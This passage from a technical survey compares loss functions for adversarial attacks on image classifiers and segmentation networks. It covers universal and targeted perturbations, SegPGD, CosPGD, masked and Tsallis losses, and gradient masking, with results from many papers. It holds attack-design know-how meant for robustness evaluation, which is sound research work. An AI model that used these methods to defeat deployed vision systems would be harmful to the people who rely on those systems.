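| Cross-entropy | 59.9% | 52.8% | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Least-likely-class cross-entropy | 57.3% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 58.4% |
| Margin | 57.0% | 43.6% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
| Feature loss | 35.1% | 45.3% | 73.7% | 47.3% |

The loss matters more when perturbations are transferred to other networks than on the source model. With direct optimisation, the cosine loss gave a fooling rate about 11 points higher than cross-entropy from either source, compared with 2 points on the source models. One possible reason is that the cosine loss lowers the logits of similar classes along with the correct one. A perturbation that removes evidence for a whole group of classes may still work on a network with different decision boundaries. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the advantage over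 cross-entropy disappears with the generator.

A high fooling rate on the source model does not reliably predict transfer to other models. The feature loss fooled VGG-19 on 95.6% of images, nearly as many as the cosine loss (96.3%). On the three target networks outside the VGG family, it averaged only 30%, compared with 55% for the cosine loss. The averages in the table understate this gap because they include VGG-16, which closely resembles VGG-19 and which both perturbations fooled on more than 90% of images.

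The margin loss again shows little advantage over cross-entropy for untargeted attacks. Across both sources, both methods and both sets of training images, it did better in only one of 32 transfer comparisons, by 0.1 points.

The fooling rate also depends heavily on the target network. Weng and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with the cosine loss, and these fooled VGG-16 on 80.9% of images and GoogLeNet on 57.5%.

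Defences can change the order of the losses. Weng and colleagues took the perturbations they had computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on defended versions of the network. With direct optimisation and ImageNet images, the results included the following:

- On the most resistant of the adversarially trained versions, every loss had a fooling rate between 10.5% and 12.8%, which leaves little room for a difference.
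- When a second network cleaned the images before classification, the feature loss reached 46.5% and the other five between 17.7% and 27.9%.
- On a version trained on a mixture of ordinary and artificially stylised photographs, the cosine loss reached 74.4% and the feature loss only 28.8%.

The feature loss was thus the best of the six against one defence and the worst against another.

### Targeted attacks and a useful duplicate

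For targeted attacks, Weng and colleagues compared three losses on eight target classes. The table gives the targeted fooling rate on the source models, averaged over classes and networks.

| Loss | Direct, ImageNet | Direct, COCO | Generator, ImageNet | Generator, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 78.1% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 76.7% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 73.4% |

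Targeted relative cross-entropy has the same gradient as plain cross-entropy, so the last two rows are effectively two runs of the same attack. Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference between these two rows is the best available measure of how much their results vary by chance.

With direct optimisation, the two versions never differed by more than 0.5 points on any network. The margin loss beat both by about 1.5 points on ImageNet and nearly 4 on COCO, more than chance variation of up to 0.5 points would produce.

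The generator was much less stable. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, the two versions of cross-entropy scored 54.7% and 58.9%, a difference of 4.2 points, even though they are effectively the same loss. Differences of 1 to 3 points between the averages in the generator columns therefore mean little. Some differences on single networks are too large to dismiss, but they don't consistently favor one loss. The margin loss reached 73.2% on ResNet-50, at least 14 points above cross-entropy, but 62.6% on VGG-19, at least 10 points below it.

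A second measurement suggests that targeted losses find similar perturbations. Weng and colleagues computed direct perturbations for the class "goose" on ResNet-50, fed each one alone into DenseNet-121 and correlated the resulting logits. The correlation was 0.90 between cross-entropy and the margin loss, and 0.92 between plain and relative cross-entropy, which should give the same attack. Changing the loss thus changed the perturbation little more than rerunning the same attack. Correlations were much lower between perturbations from different source models.

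The margin loss does best on targeted transfer. With direct optimisation on ImageNet and ResNet-50 as the source model, its perturbations moved an average of 11.8% of images to the target class on DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, compared with 8.6% and 7.9% for the two versions of cross-entropy. With the generator, the figures were 21.5% for the margin loss and 12.7% and 14.5% for cross-entropy. The margin loss also came first on COCO. With VGG-19 as the source model, however, no loss averaged more than 2%, so whether targeted transfer worked at all depended on the source model.

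### Five runs of three logit losses

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, unusually, report the spread between runs. In the mutual-influence paper, they computed targeted perturbations for the class "sea lion" on five networks, five times for each loss. They compared a loss that only raises the target's logit, the margin loss with a floor, and a version of the margin loss that blocks the gradient through the rival class. The table gives the targeted and then the untargeted fooling rate in per cent, each with its standard deviation.

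| Network | Target logit only | Margin with floor | Margin with floor, rival blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.1 ± 1.1 / 89.2 ± 0.4 | 57.6 ± 1.4 / 90.2 ± 0.3 | 49.4 ± 1.2 / 90.5 ± 0.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.9 ± 1.1 / 71.6 ± 0.8 | 57.9 ± 2.3 / 71.7 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 2.2 / 73.0 ± 1.5 |
| VGG16 | 79.0 ± 0.6 / 91.0 ± 0.3 | 80.3 ± 0.5 / 90.1 ± 0.4 | 82.8 ± 0.7 / 93.5 ± 0.3 |
| VGG19 | 73.1 ± 0.8 / 90.8 ± 0.2 | 75.5 ± 0.6 / 88.2 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 2.5 / 92.7 ± 0.1 |
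| ResNet152 | 69.1 ± 0.4 / 80.1 ± 0.8 | 71.4 ± 0.5 / 80.2 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 2.1 / 81.3 ± 1.1 |

The version with the blocked gradient has the highest untargeted rate on all five networks, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that it is generally the best. But the attack's goal is to make the networks classify images as "sea lion", and the ordinary margin loss does this most often on average (68.5%, against 66.7% with the gradient blocked and 65.0% for the target logit alone).

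Most of that lead comes from AlexNet, where the ordinary margin loss is 8 points ahead of the blocked version and more than 10 ahead of the target logit. These gaps are several times the standard deviations. On GoogLeNet, all three targeted rates are within 1.5 points of each other, with standard deviations of up to 2.3, so the experiment can't show which loss is better there.

The same paper states that cross-entropy leads to lower fooling rates overall. Weng's results for direct attacks partly support this. Targeted cross-entropy had a lower fooling rate than the margin loss on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but its rate was about a point higher on VGG-16 with ImageNet images.

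All runs in the ablation use the same target class, and the choice of class can affect the fooling rate more than the choice of loss. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet with eight different target classes, the targeted fooling rate had a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points across the classes. Replacing the ImageNet training images with any of three other collections changed the average by only about a point.

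### Changing only the weight of each image

Cosine, margin and logit losses change both the direction and the weight, so testing the weighting argument by itself requires an experiment that keeps the direction unchanged.

In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) replaced the cross-entropy L of each image with ln(L + 1), with the same aim as the cap. The gradient weight becomes (1 − p)/(1 + L), so a fooled image with p = 0.001 has a weight of 0.13 instead of the 0.999 it has under plain cross-entropy. Unlike ln(L), this loss gives no extra weight to confidently correct images, which still have a weight of 0.001 at p = 0.999.

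They tested the change on CIFAR-10 with a generator that receives random noise instead of an image, so its output is the same for every image. The attack can also distort each image slightly, in the same way for all images. With the logarithm, the attack succeeded more often than with plain cross-entropy at most points during training, and it improved faster. They show the difference only as curves, without numbers. The result agrees with Shafahi's finding that a cap helps, which also came without numbers.

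The full attack changed 84.3% of labels on a CIFAR-10 version of VGG19 without any distortion, compared with 66.6% for an earlier generator. The two attacks also use different generator networks, so we can't attribute the whole 18-point difference to the logarithm.

Better evidence that weights matter comes from an experiment that kept the loss fixed. Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran their class-discriminative attack on five CIFAR-100 classes with the losses they had settled on (bounded logit for the attacked classes, cross-entropy for the rest), and varied how much the attacked images counted:

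| Training batches | Loss of accuracy, attacked classes | Loss of accuracy, protected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Half attacked, half protected | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Random (one attacked image to 19 protected) | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Random, attacked images weighted 19 times | 48.2 points | 19.4 points |
| Attacked classes only | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |

With random batches, the protected images outnumbered the attacked ones so heavily that the attack almost failed. Multiplying the attacked images' loss by 19 made the attack work again, so the weights alone changed the result by 40 points. An ordinary universal attack should be much less sensitive to the weights, because it aims to change the label of every image and can often move the images in the same direction.

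The last row also shows that the effect of adding protected images depends on the loss. An attack trained only on the five classes damages nearly all classes. Adding protected images reduced that damage by 36 points with the bounded loss. But with plain cross-entropy on the attacked classes, the protected classes still lost 50.5 points, so adding their images achieved little.

### Capped cross-entropy against a logit loss

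In one comparison across several networks, Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested capped cross-entropy against a logit loss, using 10,000 ImageNet training images, 20 passes, a perturbation limit of 10 and a cap of 9. They used two optimisers, ordinary PGD with batches of 250 and their own gradient aggregation, which sums the gradients from many small batches before taking the sign.

The table gives the fooling rate on the source model, then the average on the other four networks.

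| Source model | PGD, logit | PGD, capped | Aggregation, logit | Aggregation, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.2% / 44.9% | 96.0% / 46.5% | 96.6% / 51.1% | 97.2% / 52.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.9% / 65.0% | 90.7% / 63.0% | 86.5% / 70.4% | 90.6% / 69.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.6% / 57.2% | 93.5% / 54.2% | 95.0% / 60.6% | 98.0% / 60.7% |
| VGG19 | 93.9% / 58.5% | 92.9% / 54.3% | 96.1% / 61.5% | 97.4% / 59.2% |
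| ResNet152 | 90.8% / 62.0% | 90.8% / 62.4% | 93.3% / 65.2% | 93.2% / 67.8% |

Neither capped cross-entropy nor the logit loss is the better choice in general. With PGD, their average fooling rates on the source models were practically equal, at 92.8% and 92.5% respectively. With aggregation, capped cross-entropy's lead grew to 1.8 points, mainly because of GoogLeNet and VGG16. In transfer, the logit loss was ahead with both optimisers when the source model was GoogLeNet or VGG19, and capped cross-entropy was ahead when it was AlexNet or ResNet152.

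The optimiser had a more consistent effect. Aggregation improved transfer for every source model and both losses, by 3.0 to 6.5 points, but it needs two to four times as many gradients per image. To check whether the extra gradients explained the gain, Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran the small steps without summing the gradients. The version with the sum did clearly better.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues did not include uncapped cross-entropy, so their results can't show what the cap contributes. On VGG-16, they report a fooling rate of 93.5% with a cap, and Weng and colleagues report 96.2% without one. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the cap's effect either, because Weng and colleagues' attack also used twice as many images, smaller batches and Adam.

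### Optimiser, training images and network

Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that adding momentum alone affected the fooling rate more than the choice between the two losses did. With PGD and capped cross-entropy, momentum raised the average fooling rate on the source models from 92.8% to 95.2%, and the rate on VGG16 from 93.5% to 97.4%.

The optimiser made a far larger difference in the CIFAR-10 test by Shafahi and colleagues, which used 5,000 training images and batches of 128. These are the results for all four optimisers:

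| Optimiser | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient ascent | 42.56% |
| PGD (sign steps) | 13.79% |
| Adam | 13.30% |
| Gradient ascent with momentum | 13.08% |

Shafahi and colleagues explain that PGD and Adam normalise the gradient, which makes them faster and less sensitive to the step size. But momentum gave the best result without normalising the gradient. All four optimisers used a step size of 1. With that setting, a sign step moves each pixel by a full unit, whereas plain gradient ascent moves it by the value of the gradient, which may be tiny. Momentum lengthens such steps by adding up gradients that agree. Plain gradient ascent may therefore have done worse mainly because its steps were too short, and a larger step size might have closed much of the 29-point gap.

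The same caution applies to comparisons of losses. Losses differ in the size of their gradients and in how that size changes as the attack succeeds, so with plain gradient ascent, a comparison that uses one step size for all of them would partly measure how well that step size suits each loss. PGD and Adam reduce this problem because their updates are largely unaffected by a constant factor in the gradient, but they don't remove it. For example, a margin loss with its floor at zero has no gradient on fooled images. At a fooling rate of 88%, only two or three images in a batch of 20 contribute to the gradient, so each update is noisy and may need a smaller step than with cross-entropy.

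The number of training images can also matter. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues cut it from 10,000 to 500, the average fooling rate of PGD with capped cross-entropy fell from 92.8% to 63.0%. The rate hardly changed on AlexNet (from 96.0% to 92.4%) but fell from 90.8% to 23.4% on ResNet152. If the attack still made 20 passes, 500 images in batches of 250 allowed only 40 updates instead of 800, so part of the drop may come from stopping too soon. Aggregation, which calculates many more gradients from the same images, reached 78.6%. Weng and colleagues found that the size of the training set had little effect on ResNet-50, where as few as 100 images gave high fooling rates.

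Whether the network has learned to resist universal perturbations matters more than any of these choices. Shafahi and colleagues used their strongest attack on several versions of the same CIFAR-10 network. Under this attack, the undefended version had 9.2% accuracy, a version trained on per-image PGD attacks had 86.1%, and one trained on universal perturbations had 91.8%, less than 2 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images.

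## Does bounding the loss matter when one image carries many predictions?

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. An image can have 100,000 pixels or more, and an attacker wants one perturbation to change as many of their labels as possible. Even when computing a new perturbation for each image, the attacker must therefore make trade-offs between pixels, much as a universal perturbation requires trade-offs between images.

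Each pixel's gradient weight therefore affects the direction of the PGD step. The earlier proof that a cap hardly matters for a single image assumed one prediction per image, so it does not apply here.

Researchers report two measures of what remains after an attack. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, gives every class the same importance, however few pixels it has. For a class s,

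IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s)

TP_s is the number of pixels of class s that the model labels correctly, FP_s the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN_s the number it misses. The counts cover the whole test set, and mIoU is the average IoU over classes. Suppose a scene has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and an attack turns every pedestrian pixel into "road". Pixel accuracy is still 90%, but the IoU is 90% for road and 0% for pedestrian, so mIoU is 45%.

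### How misclassified pixels take over the gradient

A model might label 900 of an image's 1,000 pixels correctly, each with p = 0.95, and the other 100 wrongly, each with p = 0.01. Cross-entropy would then give each correct pixel a weight of 0.05 and each wrong one a weight of 0.99.

Suppose that brightening one input pixel would push the 900 correct labels towards an error and the 100 wrong ones back towards the truth, with equal strength per label before weighting. The correct labels contribute 900 × 0.05 = +45 to the gradient, and the wrong ones contribute −100 × 0.99 = −99. The sum is −54, so PGD darkens the pixel, which pushes the 900 correct labels further from an error while making the 100 wrong ones more wrong.

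Networks misclassify some pixels before the attack starts. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, adversarially trained networks label only about 70% of clean pixels correctly. The other 30% have a weight of at least 0.5 from the first step.

*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked correctly classified and misclassified pixels separately during an attack on an adversarially trained network. The misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss, even though raising their loss any further changed no labels.

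### Changing the weights during the attack

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, splits the loss over N pixels into two parts:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_(correct pixels) L_j + λ/N · Σ_(wrong pixels) L_k

At step t of T, λ is (t − 1)/(2T). It starts at 0, so the loss at the first step excludes the misclassified pixels. It then rises almost to 1/2, the value at which both groups count equally and the attack uses plain cross-entropy. In the example, the sum falls from +45 at the first step to +9 halfway through the attack, and turns negative about five eighths of the way through, when λ passes 0.31.

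Gu and colleagues bring misclassified pixels back into the loss because a pixel that the attack ignores can become correctly classified again. In their tests, raising λ during the attack lowered mIoU more than ignoring misclassified pixels throughout or fixing λ at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that a hard split disregards the model's confidence and makes the gradient jump when a label changes. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, which equals

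p_y / √(Σ_i p_i²)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. If a single wrong class has all the remaining probability, this factor is 0.999 for a correct pixel in the example and 0.010 for a wrong one. The contributions become +44.9 and −1.0.

These figures treat the cosine as a fixed weight within each step, whereas the printed formula takes the gradient of the whole product of cosine and cross-entropy. With two classes, this product peaks at a p of about 0.4 and falls towards zero as p does, so an attack using the printed formula would pull confidently misclassified pixels back towards the decision boundary.

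### Masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) propose three losses. **Masked cross-entropy** is −ln p for a correctly labelled pixel and 0 for a wrong one, equivalent to SegPGD with λ fixed at 0. The loss drops suddenly when a pixel becomes misclassified, which would disrupt APGD's step-size rule, so they apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

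**Balanced masked cross-entropy** also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. It targets mIoU, which an attacker can't optimise one image at a time because it depends on the whole test set. Removing FP_s from the denominator of IoU_s gives the accuracy on class s, which is at least as large as IoU_s, so the average accuracy over classes is an upper bound on mIoU. The balanced loss aims to lower this bound. With the class sizes of the street scene, a pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel.

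**The Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how far two probability distributions are from their midpoint. Between the model's output and a one-hot label, it depends only on p and simplifies to

L_JS = ln 2 + ½ · [ p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p) ]

This is 0 at p = 1 and rises to ln 2, about 0.69, as p approaches 0. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by (p/2) · ln(1 + 1/p), so a pixel's weight is

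(1 − p) · (p/2) · ln(1 + 1/p)

The weight falls gradually towards zero as a pixel is misclassified more confidently, so the divergence still discourages changes that would make a wrong pixel correct again.

| Loss | 900 correct pixels | 100 wrong pixels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | +45 | −99 | −54 |
| SegPGD, first step | +45 | 0 | +45 |
| SegPGD, halfway | +33.8 | −24.8 | +9 |
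| SegPGD, near the end | +22.5 | −49.5 | −27 |
| CosPGD, cosine as a fixed weight | +44.9 | −1.0 | +43.9 |
| Masked cross-entropy | +45 | 0 | +45 |
| Jensen-Shannon | +15.4 | −2.3 | +13.1 |

The smaller total for Jensen-Shannon is not a disadvantage with PGD's sign steps. All these losses differ from cross-entropy only in how much weight they give each pixel.

### Why the first comparisons mislead

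Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. After 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8, PGD with plain cross-entropy reduced the mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%.

They also show an image in which PGD and SegPGD made the model label most of the scene as one class that was already present. Both attacks left the region that really belonged to that class correctly labeled, whereas CosPGD changed its label too.

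Gu's results make the differences in mIoU less convincing. Gu and colleagues used the same architecture, dataset, limit, step size and number of steps, and report an mIoU of 2.85% after plain PGD. Two separately trained networks therefore differed about as much under the same attack as PGD and SegPGD did in Agnihotri's test.

Croce and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing six networks at three perturbation limits each, with 300 steps per attack. Of the five single attacks, masked cross-entropy left the lowest pixel accuracy in 11 of the 18 cases, and its balanced version left the lowest mIoU in 15. They conclude that SegPGD and CosPGD can seriously overestimate robustness.

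However, the three new losses had a better optimiser. SegPGD and CosPGD ran on plain PGD with a fixed step size, while the new losses ran on APGD with a shrinking perturbation limit. The limit is twice its final value for the first 30% of the steps, one and a half times for the next 30% and the final value for the last 40%, and the attack projects the perturbation back within the limit each time it shrinks. Croce and colleagues also computed CosPGD's cosine from sigmoid outputs, which treat each class separately, although the published attack uses softmax.

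In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using APGD and the shrinking limit for every loss. Both groups attacked the same adversarially trained network, UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, on PASCAL VOC. These are the results at a limit of 12, given as pixel accuracy and then mIoU, where lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
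|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | not in the comparison | 53.1% / 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% / 15.8% | 35.9% / 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% / 26.4% | 34.6% / 12.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% / 15.1% | 38.4% / 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% / 10.3% | 31.5% / 10.1% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9% / 6.7% | not in the comparison |

The results for Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy, which used the same optimiser both times, agree to within 0.2 points. CosPGD improved by 22 points of pixel accuracy and overtook Jensen-Shannon. Most of its apparent weakness in 2023 therefore came from the way Croce and colleagues ran it, though the switch from sigmoid to softmax may explain some of the change.

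Plain cross-entropy was still the weakest attack loss in the retest. With the same optimiser and number of steps, it left accuracy at least 14 points higher than any of the other losses did.

### The effect grows with the budget

Matyasko and colleagues tested each of seven networks with three limits. The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU for some of the adversarially trained networks. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes.

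| Loss | PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, limit 4 | PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, limit 8 | ADE20K, Segmenter, limit 4 | ADE20K, Segmenter, limit 12 | Cityscapes, PSPNet, limit 0.25 | Cityscapes, PSPNet, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 / 65.5 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 57.0 / 17.3 | 19.8 / 3.9 | 72.0 / 34.9 | 16.2 / 6.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.7 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 55.5 / 16.5 | 10.4 / 2.0 | 66.9 / 34.1 | 12.4 / 5.8 |
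| CosPGD | 88.8 / 65.0 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 55.7 / 16.8 | 9.6 / 2.0 | 64.7 / 32.1 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 55.6 / 16.6 | 10.7 / 2.1 | 66.0 / 32.4 | 3.8 / 1.8 |
| Masked | 89.2 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 56.8 / 17.8 | 9.8 / 2.1 | 63.7 / 32.8 | 2.7 / 1.6 |

On UPerNet at a limit of 4, the five losses give accuracies within half a point of each other, and masked cross-entropy is slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. At a limit of 12, masked cross-entropy is ahead by more than 21 points.

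Croce and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. When the perturbation is small, most pixels stay correctly classified and the misclassified ones are only just past the decision boundary, so they may become correct again if the attack ignores them. With a larger perturbation, the misclassified pixels are far from the boundary and rarely return, so the attack can safely concentrate on the pixels that are still correct.

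This may also explain why masking worked poorly for Gu and colleagues. Their step size was a third of the budget, so a single step could easily carry an ignored pixel back across the boundary. APGD, by contrast, can reduce its step size.

The 2025 paper *SemSegBench & DetecBench* presents a benchmark for segmentation and object detection that includes both SegPGD and CosPGD. It describes CosPGD as the state of the art for tasks with a prediction at every pixel. Matyasko's results support ranking CosPGD above SegPGD. Across all 21 settings, CosPGD's average rank among six attacks (1 is best) was 2.81 for accuracy and 2.57 for mIoU, compared with 4.05 and 3.52 for SegPGD. Masked cross-entropy ranked ahead of CosPGD for accuracy (2.43) but behind it for mIoU (2.76).

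### A loss with an adjustable weight

The sixth attack uses Matyasko's own loss, the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

When q is below 1, this loss can't exceed 1/(1 − q), and it approaches plain cross-entropy as q approaches 1. A pixel's weight is p^(1−q) · (1 − p), which is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), so the attacker can use q to choose the confidence at which a pixel counts most. At q = 0, the loss is the probability loss 1 − p, and the weight peaks at p = 0.5. At q = −2, the peak moves to p = 0.75.

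Changing q leaves each pixel's direction unchanged, so comparing values of q shows the effect of the weights unusually clearly. On UPerNet at a limit of 12, accuracy under attack was 52.4% with q = 1, 34.2% with q = 0 and 31.5% with q = −1. Weighting therefore made a difference of 21 points, although APGD may also have chosen different step sizes, since it responds to the loss. At a limit of 4, the best of the six values of q beat plain cross-entropy by only 0.2 points.

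No single q was best everywhere. Matyasko and colleagues therefore increase q from −2 to 1 during the attack, so that the attack begins with pixels the model classifies correctly and confidently and ends with plain cross-entropy, as SegPGD does. They chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images.

The schedule had the best average rank, 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU, but its lead in accuracy over the next-best loss was never more than 0.8 points and usually 0.2 or less. When Croce and colleagues repeated their attacks on UPerNet with three random seeds, the accuracy for a single loss had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. On the Cityscapes network at a limit of 1, the schedule left 4.1% accuracy, more than CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon or masked cross-entropy did.

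### The worst case over several losses

Since different losses fool different pixels and images, Croce and colleagues combine their three losses in an evaluation called SEA. It runs an attack with each loss for 300 steps and, for pixel accuracy, keeps the most damaging result for each image. Finding the worst mIoU is harder because changing one image's perturbation changes the totals for whole classes. SEA starts from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the mIoU. The search usually stops improving after 5 to 10 rounds.

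On UPerNet at a limit of 8, SEA reduced accuracy to 71.7% and mIoU to 34.6%, compared with 73.9% and 38.4% for the best single losses. At a limit of 12, SEA reduced accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, compared with 31.5% and 6.7%. At a limit of 4, SEA improved on the best single loss by only 0.1 points of accuracy.

SEA uses three times as many gradient steps as a single attack, but longer runs don't explain the gain. Increasing the number of steps per loss from 300 to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points. Some of the gain may still come from keeping the best of three runs for each image, which would help even if all three used the same loss.

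Matyasko and colleagues found the same benefit when they combined attacks with different fixed values of q. The combination was stronger than the best single value in every setting they tested. Evaluating a segmentation model's robustness therefore requires several losses, at least when the budget is large enough for the choice of loss to matter.

### Bounded losses in training

Training against a stronger attack does not always make a network more robust. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes against three-step attacks and tested it with 100 steps of PGD. Training against SegPGD instead of PGD raised the remaining mIoU from 3.95% to 13.04%. With seven-step training attacks, the two scores were much closer, at 22.8% and 23.13%. The test attack used plain cross-entropy, so these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. Croce and colleagues tried adversarial training with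 their own losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

Mummadi and colleagues applied their capped loss to Cityscapes when training against shared perturbations, which have to work across the pixels of several images at once. The cap can stop a few pixels from dominating only if it limits each pixel's loss before averaging. Even then, their cap of 1.61 is too low to guarantee that a pixel has been fooled when it reaches the cap, because with 19 classes a correctly classified pixel can have a loss of up to ln 19, or about 2.94.

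They report that the defence made the segmentation network about five times as robust to universal perturbations and reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. The perturbations that still fooled it were large enough to see clearly. As in their image classification experiments, the figures don't separate the effect of the cap from that of sharing perturbations.

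## Does the loss matter when each image gets its own perturbation?

When an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image and the model makes one prediction per image, the whole perturbation budget goes towards changing that prediction. Capping cross-entropy then makes almost no difference, because PGD's sign step discards the weight the loss gives the gradient. A different loss can still help by pushing the image towards a different wrong class or by avoiding gradients so small that they round to zero.

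On most networks neither effect is large. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They put the typical difference between PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the margin loss at "a few percentage points or less".

In Croce and Hein's detailed tables, the choice of loss also makes little difference on most networks, although the averages suggest otherwise. They attacked 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity perturbations, using APGD with five restarts of 100 steps. The networks kept an average accuracy of 54.0% under cross-entropy and 49.5% under the margin loss, but on 35 of them the two losses came within 2.5 points of each other. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on at least 13 networks, though never by more than 1.3 points. Without two networks on which cross-entropy failed almost completely,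 the average gap shrinks to about 1.7 points.

### A gap that came from the step length

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined rejects an image as adversarial if random noise changes the model's output too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. The researchers who proposed it tested it with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss.

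Tramèr and colleagues found a gap of more than 23 points suspicious, so they read the code. It used a custom version of PGD that multiplied the raw gradient by the step size and added the result to the image. It did not take the sign of the gradient or normalise it in any other way, so the size of the gradient determined how far each step moved the image.

The gradient's length varies far more with cross-entropy than with the margin loss. The cross-entropy gradient often has a length of 0.00001 or less when the model is confident in the correct class, and it can reach 1 when the two leading classes are almost tied. The length of the margin loss's gradient usually changes by no more than a factor of ten.

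Suppose the step size is 0.01, the budget is 0.1 and the gradient at a pixel is 0.00001. A hundred steps with the raw gradient then move the pixel by 0.00001 in total, a ten-thousandth of the budget. If each step used only the gradient's sign, ten steps would use up the budget. The cross-entropy attack could therefore fail on confidently classified images because it hardly changed them.

The researchers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign deliberately. Because they did, their result doesn't show how the two losses compare under standard PGD. The choice also affected the defence, which used the number of such steps to estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign.

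Other search settings can matter just as much. One re-evaluation of a defence that combines several deliberately diverse networks kept the original evaluation code and changed only how the attack searched. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times from different starting points lowered it to 7%.

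### When the gradient rounds to zero

Taking the sign turns a small gradient into a full step, but only if the computer can represent the gradient. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers much smaller than 10⁻³⁸.

The table shows how the cross-entropy gradient changes as the lead of the correct class, the first of three, grows. The gradient is p − 1 for the correct logit and p_i for each of the others.

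| Logits | Exact gradient | Gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | (−9 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵) | nearly the same |
| (20, 0, 0) | (−4 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹) | (0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹) |
| (200, 0, 0) | (−3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, p is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. This happens once the correct class's logit leads by about 17. The gradient still pushes the wrong logits up, but it no longer pushes the correct one down. In the third row, the probabilities of the wrong classes are also too small to store, so the whole gradient and its sign are zero, and PGD stays where it started. This happens at a much smaller lead in half precision, a format with a narrower range that some researchers use to save computing time.

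Rescaling the logits doesn't change any prediction, so a network can have such logits without being any harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking, where the network looks robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which PGD could attack only after they divided its logits by a constant. The network comes from Atzmon and colleagues and classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, using a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255). They show the accuracy for each divisor only as a curve.

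Their tables do give figures for the original logits on the full test set. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 78.94% under APGD and under all six versions of PGD tested (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). Results identical to two decimal places are a warning sign, since changing the step size normally changes a working attack's results at least slightly. The margin loss, which has no probabilities to round, left accuracy at about 40%.

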